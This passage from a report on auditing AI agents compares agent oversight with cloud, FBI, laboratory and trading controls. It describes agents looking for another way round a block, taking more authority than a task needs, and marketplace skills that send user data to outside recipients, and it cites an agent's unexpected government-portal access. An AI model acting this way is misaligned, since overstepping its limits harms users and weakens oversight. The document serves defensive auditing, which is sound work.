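Using a model as the grader may also favour auto mode. Actions in auto mode have often already passed a model's check that the user wanted them. If that check mistakes a vague request for consent, a similar model may make the same mistake when grading the session. Manual sessions haven't been through that check, so the grader would find more of their faults.

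The flagged sessions are therefore only weak evidence that auto mode causes less harm than manual approval. The planted commands are better evidence, because the testers and the check were tested on the same cases.

An organisation could run a fairer comparison on its own sessions. It could randomly assign low-risk projects to one mode or the other, draw a random sample of all sessions, and remove the approval prompts from the records before grading so that the grader can't tell the modes apart. People should also grade some of the sessions without seeing the model's scores. The organisation should publish counts for several levels of harm, because if the model scores everything one point too low, a count of sessions at 7 or above will miss every true 7.

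### Three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session

When the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another approach without involving the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Users can't change these thresholds, according to Anthropic's documentation. The limit of three catches an agent that keeps trying to get past the same obstacle, and the limit of twenty catches one whose blocked attempts are scattered among permitted actions.

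In Anthropic's earlier test, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. At that rate, a session would collect twenty mistaken blocks after about 5,000 actions, so a shorter session that reaches twenty is worth reading. The check may lack information about the company's systems and treat the company's own storage as external, which an administrator can correct, or the agent may keep trying to exceed its limits.

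Auto mode resumes as soon as the user approves the action in the prompt, so a fallback to manual approval can end with one careless click. An auditor shouldn't take a fallback as proof that somebody examined the session, particularly since the testers refused so few dangerous commands after 50 prompts.

In an unattended run, the agent has no user to ask. Anthropic's earlier post describes Claude Code ending such a run when it reached either threshold. According to the current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run, but the agent keeps working. Auditors should review these sessions first, because a person may never have looked at them.

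Sessions that stay below both thresholds need some attention too. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included at least one block. A team with 500 sessions a month and a similar rate would have about 50 to review, few enough for one person to handle.

### Tests of agents that take more authority than they need

An agent can overstep during an innocent task. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that delete unrelated files or rewrite settings that the user never mentioned. Anthropic reports that when one of its staff asked Claude Code to set up read-only access to billing data, the agent tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account. An automated check stopped the request, which would otherwise have granted far more access than the task required.

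In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested this tendency in 544 simulated tasks. Each task offered three tools with narrow access and three with broad access, and any of the six could do the job. To look up a meeting, for instance, an agent might choose between a tool that reads only the calendar and one that also opens email and files. The researchers made the narrow tools fail temporarily, with errors such as a lost connection, to see what the agent would try next.

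Six of the eleven models used a broad tool too early in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.

Failures made GPT-5.2 much more likely to choose a broad tool. It chose one immediately in 5 tasks, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. An auditor can therefore search the log for failed actions and read what the agent did next.

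But the test defined "too early" strictly. An agent that tried two narrow tools and then a broad one failed, because a third narrow tool remained. In real work, two failures may be a fair reason to try something else. The tools were also simulated, and newer models have since replaced several of the models tested. The 30% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how often agents overstep in a company.

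Telling the models to prefer narrow tools helped, but less once tools began to fail. Training them to refuse harmful requests had mixed results. One model's rate of broad tool use fell from 68.8% to 62.5%, while another's rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training them specifically to choose narrow tools worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0%.

Even a narrow tool can do too much. A calendar tool might return a year of meetings when the user asked only about Tuesday. So Surapani and colleagues also want limits on what the agent asks a tool to do, how much data the tool returns, and how much authority the agent passes to helper agents.

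Tu and Tu measured authority action by action and trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to use less of it. They scored each action from 0 to 1 on six kinds of authority: changing things, running programs, reaching outside the environment, opening sensitive data, affecting many things at once, and leaving lasting changes. Each task had a stated level that it needed of each kind. For each kind,

excess = max(highest level used − level needed, 0)

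Suppose a user only wants advice on a bug, so the task needs a level of 0 for changing things. The agent edits the file anyway, which scores 0.6. The excess is 0.6, and the agent can't offset it by reading less data than the task allowed. Because the formula takes the highest level in the session, one unneeded edit counts the same as fifty. The formula also measures what the agent tried to do, whereas the CreepScope measure counts permissions the agent merely held.

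After training on 1,500 artificial tasks, the model made 2,896 attempts at 500 new ones. It completed 98.48% of them without excess authority or other violations, up from 64.36%, and 0.79% with excess authority, down from 4.56%.

Most of the first improvement came from finishing more tasks. The trained model had 988 more clean successes than the original, but only 109 fewer successes with excess authority. Tu and Tu ran the training three times and reported the best run in full. They chose that run using 206 of the same 500 tasks, of which it completed about 98% cleanly, compared with about 86% for each of the other two runs. Repeating the training would probably give a weaker result. They recommend such training only as an addition to permission checks and sandboxes.

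Another approach is to have software work out the permissions for each task in advance. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* tested how well AI models can do this on 120 realistic command-line tasks. For each task, the model had to list which files the agent would need to read, change or run, and the researchers compared its list with one that people had reviewed. The models often left out permissions the task needed and granted some it didn't need.

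Giving the models more time to reason didn't fix this. Some became more consistently generous and others more consistently strict. Splitting the job in two worked better. The model first went through the task step by step to list everything it might need, then removed any item it couldn't justify. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for the models that had been too strict.

An auditor who uses a model to decide what an agent needed should expect the audit to miss some overuse and to report some that didn't happen. For example, if the model's list omits a file that the task required, the audit will count the agent's use of that file as overuse.

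These studies measure different things, so their percentages can't be ranked. Surapani and colleagues note that the field has no agreed way to evaluate such controls. They recommend measuring wrongly refused actions, the burden on users and the quality of audit records, as well as the number of attacks prevented.

### Skills from public marketplaces

*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined agent skills that people can already install. A skill is a package of instructions, often with code, that an agent uses to do a particular job. Anyone can publish one, and users usually see only its final output.

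One skill recorded a user's periods of concentrated work and charted them. It also included instructions for the agent to send the report, along with details about the user's computer, to an outside recipient. Someone who asked for the chart did not need the report sent out or the computer details included.

The researchers considered an action over-privileged if the user's request didn't authorise it, or if the agent could complete the task without it. They applied this test only to actions that could cause harm, such as opening sensitive data or sending it elsewhere. Their software wrote requests that each skill might receive, ran the skill, and ran it again without the suspect action. If the second run still did what the user wanted, the action was unnecessary. Whether an action is over-privileged can depend on the request. Sending a report to a colleague is proper if the user asked for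 that, but over-privileged if the user only wanted to read the report.

The researchers started with 110,046 skills from public marketplaces and removed duplicates and unavailable ones, which left 68,312. The software flagged 8,328 of these as suspicious and confirmed over-privileged behaviour in 6,590, or 9.6% of the 68,312.

The 9.6% is the share of real skills that overstepped in at least one generated task. It doesn't show how often users ran into the problem, partly because it counts every skill equally, regardless of how many people use it. The software achieved an F1 score of 94.53% on 200 hand-labelled skills, but half of those were over-privileged. Its findings may be wrong more often in the full collection, where such skills are much rarer.

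Auditors can test whether an action was needed by removing it and running the task again. If Tom's agent opened the customer list while fixing a web page, the auditor can repeat the task in a copy of the system without the list. If the agent still fixes the page, it probably didn't need the list. She should repeat the test a few times, since an AI agent may take different steps on each run. She should never run it on the shop's live system.

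### How long it takes to find out

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent accessed an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access came to light in August, and the Australian government received a report of it in September. These months are enough to put limits on the delay:

| Interval | Shortest possible | Longest possible |
|---|---|---|
| From access to discovery | 32 days | 91 days |
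| From discovery to report | 1 day | 60 days |
| From access to report | 63 days | 121 days |

More frequent audits can shorten the first interval. Every week, software could list the outside systems each agent contacted and compare them with those its task required. A reviewer would then see an unexpected government portal within about a week, plus the time needed to read the list. A quarterly audit that began on 1 July and took two weeks could have found the June access by mid-July. If the access had happened on 1 July instead, the next quarterly audit wouldn't have begun until October.

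If the organisation deleted agents' logs after 30 days, the entries for an access like this one would be gone before anyone discovered the access, even in the quickest case.

To shorten the second interval, the organisation needs to decide in advance who will inform the owner of an affected system, and within how many days. Searching the logs more often does not shorten this interval. The first notice can give just the time, the address and the account the agent used. The owner can then check its own records while the auditor works out why the agent was there.

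## Using an audit method in a different domain

The refund agent's audit takes the unused share from cloud computing, the written reasons from surveillance, and the search for split payments from government purchase cards. A method that works in one field may rely on something that another field lacks.

*Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a study of ten firms by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, reports that when many firms move a trading program to a new market, they review it as if it were new, even if it has run elsewhere for years. An organisation that borrows an audit method from another domain should review it just as carefully.

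### What an audit method relies on

An auditor needs limits that she can test against the record. If she can't test the important limit, she may test an easier one instead. For example, software could confirm that all 40,000 refunds stayed under $100, and a manager who saw "100% compliant" might not realise that nobody had checked whether the goods were defective.

The log has to be complete, because the audit's result applies only to the uses it records. Suppose 10% of refunds bypass the log and 20% of those are improper, compared with 1% of the logged ones. The true rate of improper refunds is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%, nearly three times the rate in the log.

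The unit of review also has to stay the same. Suppose the auditor counts each payment call as one use, and a software update increases each call from one refund to ten. If 1% of refunds are still improper and they are scattered at random, the measured fault rate rises from 1% to 9.6% of calls, although the agent makes the same decisions.

Behaviour has to be fairly stable between audits. A clean audit in June is weak evidence about July if the supplier replaced the agent's model on 1 July. The people who deal with the system can also change their behaviour. Customers who discover that the agent accepts the complaint "it doesn't heat" may start writing that about kettles that work.

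An audit is also less useful if it finds harm that the organisation can't undo. A company can remove a dangerous permission from a cloud account before anyone misuses it, but once an FBI analyst has read someone's messages without good reason, the FBI can't reverse the invasion of privacy. The audit can then only help prevent later cases, so the organisation needs another safeguard against the first.

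Finally, the auditor should be independent of the system's owner, because the result often depends on judgement. In the earlier sample of 300 refunds, an owner auditing her own system could have counted every "can't tell" as proper, and so hidden up to twelve faults.

An organisation can sometimes make up for a missing condition, for example by checking an incomplete log against the payment company's statement. It is much harder to make up for permanent harm, or for a system that behaves differently every week.

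### Automated release of laboratory results

Many medical laboratories give software standing permission to release test results. When a machine measures the potassium in a blood sample, the software checks the result and, if it finds nothing wrong, releases it without a person reading it first. Laboratories call this autoverification.

The software follows fixed rules. *Combined strategy of knowledge‐based rule selection and historical data percentile‐based range determination* describes the original system at Zhongshan Hospital, which had 359 rules for 60 tests:

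| Type of rule | Number | What the software checks |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument range | 120 | The machine can measure values this high or low |
| Instrument alarm | 107 | The machine reported no problem |
| Limit check | 60 | The result is within a set range |
| Delta check | 60 | The result hasn't changed too much since the patient's last test |
| Critical value | 8 | The result doesn't suggest immediate danger |
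| Logic | 4 | Related results are consistent with each other |

A person had to review any report that broke one of these rules. The system in *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* also shows the specialist which rule stopped the result. The permission therefore covers only unremarkable results, and all others need prior approval.

Laboratories test the rules before using them. Croatia's *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics* call for laboratories to check every rule without letting the software release patient results. The laboratory should decide beforehand what counts as success, including the percentage of results the software should pass.

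*Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays* describes how one laboratory tested its rules for blood-clotting tests. The laboratory first ran the software on stored records. Staff picked out abnormal cases to see whether the software would hold them back, and measured how many records from January to March 2017 would pass. In May 2017 the laboratory ran the software on live cases without sending out the software's reports. A technologist and a specialist still checked every case by hand, and the laboratory compared their decisions with the software's.

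Picking out abnormal cases matters because a random sample of records may contain very few of them. Comparing the software with specialists is also useful, but it measures agreement rather than accuracy. For example, if a nurse puts the wrong patient's label on a tube and the result looks normal, both the software and the specialist may release the result.

Testing a large system takes a lot of work. *Development and implementation of an LIS-based validation system for autoverification* describes a laboratory that has 25,487 rules and software that issues about 80,000 reports a day. If a person took two minutes to test each rule, one round would take about 850 hours. The laboratory built software to do the validation instead.

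Rules also need attention after the first test. In 2021 the College of American Pathologists, which accredits laboratories, began requiring them to keep a record of their current autoverification rules. *2021 CAP Accreditation Checklists Update* (Goodman and Sarewitz, 2021) says the record must be detailed enough to help if the system fails, and that laboratories can comply by having a process to keep it current. This requirement doesn't set an interval for retesting the rules, so an organisation that borrows it has to choose one. The college does require laboratories to assess staff who perform most kinds of test at least twice in their first year and at least once a year after that.

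The college also requires proficiency testing, in which a laboratory analyses specimens sent to check its accuracy. Staff must mix these specimens into their routine work, and Goodman and Sarewitz recommend rotating them among the people who normally test patients' samples. Routine testing is a better check than a special demonstration because it covers the whole process on an ordinary day.

These tests can show that the software follows its rules and usually agrees with specialists. They don't measure how many patients are harmed because a rule was wrong. Measuring that would require following up the results the software released.

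### Limits and yearly reviews in securities trading

A trading program can send thousands of orders before anyone notices a mistake. Regulators therefore require software that blocks orders above set limits, and yearly reviews to check that the limits still work. In the United States, Rule 15c3-5 applies to brokers that trade on an exchange or give customers access to one. In the European Union, a technical standard called RTS 6 applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm.

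The table compares the American rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), with the European one, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016).

| | US Rule 15c3-5 | EU RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits set in advance | Total credit or capital for each customer and the broker; price and size of orders; duplicate orders | Price, value and size of orders; number of messages; number of times a strategy may repeat |
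| Review | At least once a year, with a written record | Self-assessment and validation report every year |
| Who signs | The chief executive certifies the controls every year | Senior management approves the report, after internal audit has checked it if the firm has such a department |
| Stress test | No set test | Twice the highest message and trading volumes of the past six months |
| Records | Surveillance staff receive reports of trades immediately | The firm compares its logs with those of exchanges, brokers and others |

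RTS 6 also deals with changes between reviews. For every material change to the trading software, the firm must record what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. While a program is trading, it must be watched by both its trader and a separate risk team that doesn't report to the trader. If a strategy repeats more than a set number of times, the system switches off until a designated person turns it back on.

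Supervisors have recently examined how well firms apply these rules. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), from the body that oversees American brokers, lists several faults that would also weaken the audit of an AI agent:

- Some firms set limits that were unreasonable for their business, or couldn't show why the limits were reasonable.
- Some exempted certain types of order from their price checks.
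- Some had no adequate procedure for raising a limit temporarily and then restoring it.
- Some ran several separate controls and never looked at the total, such as the number of messages a customer sent through different connections.
- Some kept no proper record of the yearly review, such as a list of the systems and limits they had reviewed.

FINRA doesn't report how many firms had each fault, so the list can't be used to estimate how common they are.

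The FCA found that all ten firms it reviewed had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market, and that self-assessments had improved since its 2018 review. But some firms skipped parts of RTS 6 in their self-assessments, and some tested their programs under too few market conditions. Firms that bought algorithms relied on the seller's simulations. According to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the regulator used attestations, which are formal written assurances, with two firms to make sure they improved.

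Regulators in the EU examined firms' order controls in 2024, after a sudden crash in Nordic markets in 2022. The European Securities and Markets Authority's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reports that most firms had these controls but applied them differently, and not always robustly.

All three supervisors looked mainly at whether firms had suitable controls and procedures. None published a count of the bad orders the controls stopped, or compared losses before and after the rules. The findings are therefore better evidence that yearly reviews can be careless than that they reduce harm. A firm can complete a self-assessment and still leave out its weakest area, so it helps if an outsider reads the assessment.

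ESMA also says that when a program breaks a large order into small ones, the firm has to check the total as well as each piece. The refund agent needs the same check on several refunds for one order. For AI agents in general, Surapani and colleagues list limits on combined actions among the main unsolved problems, because an agent can combine permitted actions across many tools.

### Reviews of unused permissions for agents with varied tasks

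AWS already recommends reviewing the unused permissions of AI agents. Such a review works well for the refund agent, which does much the same job every day, but less well for an agent whose tasks vary.

Suppose the shop also has an office agent that does 20 kinds of job, from following up with suppliers to updating the website. Each kind requires three permissions that no other kind uses, so the agent needs 60 in total. Each kind comes up at random, three times a year on average.

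In a 90-day window, each kind of job has about a 48% chance of not coming up (e^(−3 × 90/365) ≈ 0.48). The review would therefore list about 29 of the 60 permissions as unused, even though the agent needs them all. In a 365-day window, the chance falls to 5%, and the review would list only about three. But that short list would hide a real problem, because the agent needs only three permissions for any single job and holds 57 others.

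The auditor can group the log by kind of job instead of by date. For example, she can compare the permissions available during the last five website updates with the ones the agent used. At three updates a year, however, five examples take about 20 months to collect, and the agent may well be running on a different model by then. It is more practical to list in advance the permissions each kind of job needs, then use the log to correct the list.

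The log may also be too coarse. If the office agent has permission to run any Python program, it can do most of its work with that one permission. The auditor would count the permission as used without learning which files the programs opened. Finding that out would require records from the operating system or the services the programs contacted.

The list of permissions can also go out of date quickly. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 publicly available agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. An alert whenever somebody gives an agent a new tool is therefore at least as useful as a similar alert for a cloud account.

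If an audit removes a permission that a script needs, the script will usually stop with an error, and its owner can ask for the permission back. An AI agent may instead look for another way to do the job, as GPT-5.2 sometimes did in tests by Yang and colleagues when narrow tools failed temporarily. The auditor should therefore check what the agent does after its first few requests are denied.

The office agent's owner knows which jobs are coming up, so the auditor has to ask her which permissions are necessary. But she benefits from keeping too many, because denying the agent access interrupts her work, so someone else should make the final decision. AWS warns that automated analysis alone produces findings that nobody acts on, so the person deciding also needs the authority to remove permissions.

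The list of permissions, the alerts and the questions to the owner all carry over from cloud computing. The review period has to be measured in jobs instead of days. The share of permissions that go unused does not work as a target because it doesn't account for what each job needs.

### Written reasons from an agent

An auditor can check the reasons that FBI staff write before a search. Staff may also consider more carefully whether to search, because a lawyer will read their reasons.

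The shop can get the first benefit from its refund agent, but probably not the second. A language model can write a fluent reason for each of 40,000 refunds, and it has no career at risk. The FBI's experience doesn't show whether writing reasons would make a software agent more careful, because people wrote the FBI's reasons.

It is easier to make an agent write a reason every time than it was with FBI staff, who could avoid writing one by mislabeling a search. The shop's payment system can refuse any refund submitted without a reason, whatever label the agent gives it.

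As in the refund log described earlier, the reason has to point to evidence that the agent didn't write, such as a customer's message. Software can check that the message exists, is about the right order and arrived before the refund. A person still has to decide whether it justifies the refund.

Each refund needs its own written reason. If the agent writes one explanation for a session of 100 refunds, the auditor can't tell which evidence supported which payment. An employee who pastes the same sentence into 100 requests probably isn't thinking about them. Wording is a less useful clue with an agent, which may write 100 different sentences without looking at the evidence any more carefully.

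The biggest difficulty is independence, because the agent supplies evidence for its own audit. The reviewer should therefore judge the refund from the other evidence before reading the agent's reason.

The shop can also test whether the agent's reasons reflect the evidence. It could copy 200 old requests and change the decisive fact in each copy, for example from "it doesn't heat" to "I've changed my mind". The agent should approve the originals and refuse the altered copies. If it approves both and writes "defective" each time, its reasons are poor evidence of why it pays. The shop should repeat this test whenever the model changes, since a new model may write better explanations without making better decisions.

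The shop could test whether writing reasons improves decisions by asking for a reason in a random half of the test cases and comparing the number of mistakes in each half. If there is no difference, the reasons may still help the auditor, but the manager shouldn't count them as a safeguard against bad refunds. A written reason also doesn't stop the payment. The FBI also requires a lawyer's approval before the search, and the shop would need a similar step for refunds where a mistake would be serious.

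An agent can be required to give its reason at the same point as FBI staff were, and software can enforce this better than the FBI did. The reason has to be a reference that somebody can check rather than an explanation. Auditors can't assume that the requirement will deter an agent as it might deter a person.

### Laboratory validation for the refund agent

The refund agent has some limits that are very similar to a laboratory's rules. The shop can test these limits in the same way, with cases chosen to fall on either side of each one:

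| Test case | Correct response |
|---|---|
| A $99.99 refund for a kettle that arrived broken | Pay |
| A $100.01 refund for the same fault | Send to a clerk |
| Two $60 refunds for the same order | Pay the first, send the second to a clerk |
| A refund to a card that didn't pay for the order | Send to a clerk |
| A valid request on the day after the permission expires | Send to a clerk |

If ordinary software enforces these limits outside the agent, it should give the same answer every time. The shop can then run the tests once and repeat them only when somebody changes the software or the limits.

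A language model may give different answers to the same message. Suppose the agent wrongly accepts a particular complaint in 10% of attempts. A single test has a 90% chance of missing the problem, and ten tests have a 35% chance. The shop would need to try the same complaint 29 times to reduce the chance below 5%. Customers can also describe a fault in countless ways, so the shop can only test a sample of the agent's judgements, whereas a laboratory can test each of its rules.

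A trial run without real payments still works. The agent would recommend a decision on 300 new requests while clerks decided them as usual, without seeing its recommendations. The shop should decide beforehand how many disagreements it will accept, and it should examine every disagreement, since the clerk may be wrong. It should also add unusual cases, because 300 ordinary requests may include very few difficult ones.

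After the trial, the shop has to watch for gradual change. ESMA warns that many small adjustments to a trading program can add up to a major change that nobody has tested. If each of ten updates changes a different 1% of the refund agent's decisions, comparing each version with the previous one will never show more than a 1% change, but after the tenth update the agent will decide 10% of cases differently than it did in the trial. The auditor should keep the original test results and compare every new version with them.

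Dishonest customers may change what they say once they learn the rules, a problem that laboratories mostly don't have with blood samples. If people share the phrases that get refunds, the agent can pass the old tests while paying more false claims every week. The auditor should keep the test cases private and regularly add new ones based on recent complaints.

She could also borrow from proficiency testing by placing a few test orders through the shop's website, some with a real defect and some without. The agent would handle them along with everyone else's orders. If neither the agent nor customer service could identify the test orders, the test would be more independent than one conducted by the agent's owner.

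A laboratory holds doubtful results rather than releasing them and hoping to correct them later, and this may be the most useful practice to copy. The shop can't recover money from customers, so it should also hold a refund when the evidence conflicts, for example if the courier recorded a delivery but the customer says nothing arrived. Fixed rules can detect some of these conflicts, and they are more reliable than asking the agent whether it is sure.

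### Why a number should not be copied

Copying a threshold is riskier than copying a method. Reviewers found that 98.6% of the FBI's U.S.-person queries complied with the rules. That rate means 14 faults in 1,000 uses but 14,000 in a million, and the faults may do very different amounts of harm. The table applies this rate to three other systems. The rate is hypothetical for all three, and the trading program is invented.

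| System | Uses | Faults at 98.6% | What one fault could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent, one quarter | 40,000 | 560 | Lose about $40 |
| Large laboratory, one day | 80,000 | 1,120 | Nothing, or lead a doctor to the wrong treatment |
| Trading program | 1,000,000 | 14,000 | Lose a few cents, or a large part of the firm's capital |

To have only 14 faults in a million uses, a system would need a compliance rate of 99.9986%. Sampling could hardly confirm that rate, because by the rule of three an auditor would have to review about 214,000 uses and find no faults. At ten minutes each, the review would take almost 36,000 hours. A system that needs such a high rate also needs controls that block bad actions before they happen, like those at trading firms.

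The shop can work out its own threshold from the loss it is willing to accept:

highest acceptable fault rate = acceptable loss ÷ (number of uses × average loss per fault)

If the manager accepts a loss of $8,000 a quarter, and each improper refund costs $40, the highest acceptable fault rate is 8,000 ÷ (40,000 × 40) = 0.5%. The agent would need a compliance rate of at least 99.5%, and a rate of 98.6% would cost the shop $22,400 a quarter. The formula works badly when a few faults are far worse than the rest, because the average then hides them. The manager shouldn't use it for changes to the shop's bank account, for instance.

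Auditors who copy a percentage from another audit also need to count the same things. A shop that counted only improper payments would be using an easier test than the FBI's reviewers, who also counted missing approvals.

A rule that scales with its user's own activity is safer to borrow than one that sets a fixed number. RTS 6 requires each firm to run its stress test with twice its own six-month peak in messages. Even so, a shop that ran this test in November after a quiet summer might have a peak of 700 refunds a day and test the agent with 1,400, which would be too few if customers returned 2,000 Christmas presents on one day in January. The shop should base the test on last January's peak instead.

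### The conditions in six domains

The table compares how far each condition holds in six settings. The entries for the refund agent assume that the shop has separate accounts and keeps the evidence for each refund.

| Condition | Cloud permissions | FBI queries | Laboratory results | Securities trading | Refund agent | AI agent with varied tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The auditor can test the limits against the record | Yes for use, no for need | Partly; a person judges the reason | Yes for the fixed rules | Yes for size and price, less so for manipulation | Yes for amounts, seldom for purpose | Seldom; the user may state limits only in conversation |
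| The log is complete | Mostly; some services record less detail | No; the log missed some filtered searches | Probably, if every result passes through one system | Yes, if the firm compares it with outside records | Yes, if it matches the payment company's statement | Often not; one command can hide many actions |
| The unit of review is stable | Partly; tools define a permission differently | Partly; batches distort the rate | Yes; one result or report | Yes, if the firm also adds up split orders | Yes, if the shop adds up refunds for each order | No; it could be a call, a job or a session |
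| Behaviour is stable between audits | Yes for fixed scripts | Partly; staff and rules change | Yes, until somebody changes a rule or machine | No; firms have to retest after major changes | Partly; the model and customers' claims can change | No |
| The organisation can still undo the harm | Yes for unused access, no for stolen data | No; somebody has read the messages | Only if the doctor hasn't acted on the result | Seldom, so limits block orders first | No, but each loss is small | Depends on the job |
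| The auditor is independent of the owner | Depends on the company | Mostly, though the FBI supplies the logs | Partly; outside bodies accredit laboratories | Partly; regulators check firms' own reviews | Yes, if she doesn't report to customer service | Seldom; the user often sets the limits and checks the work |
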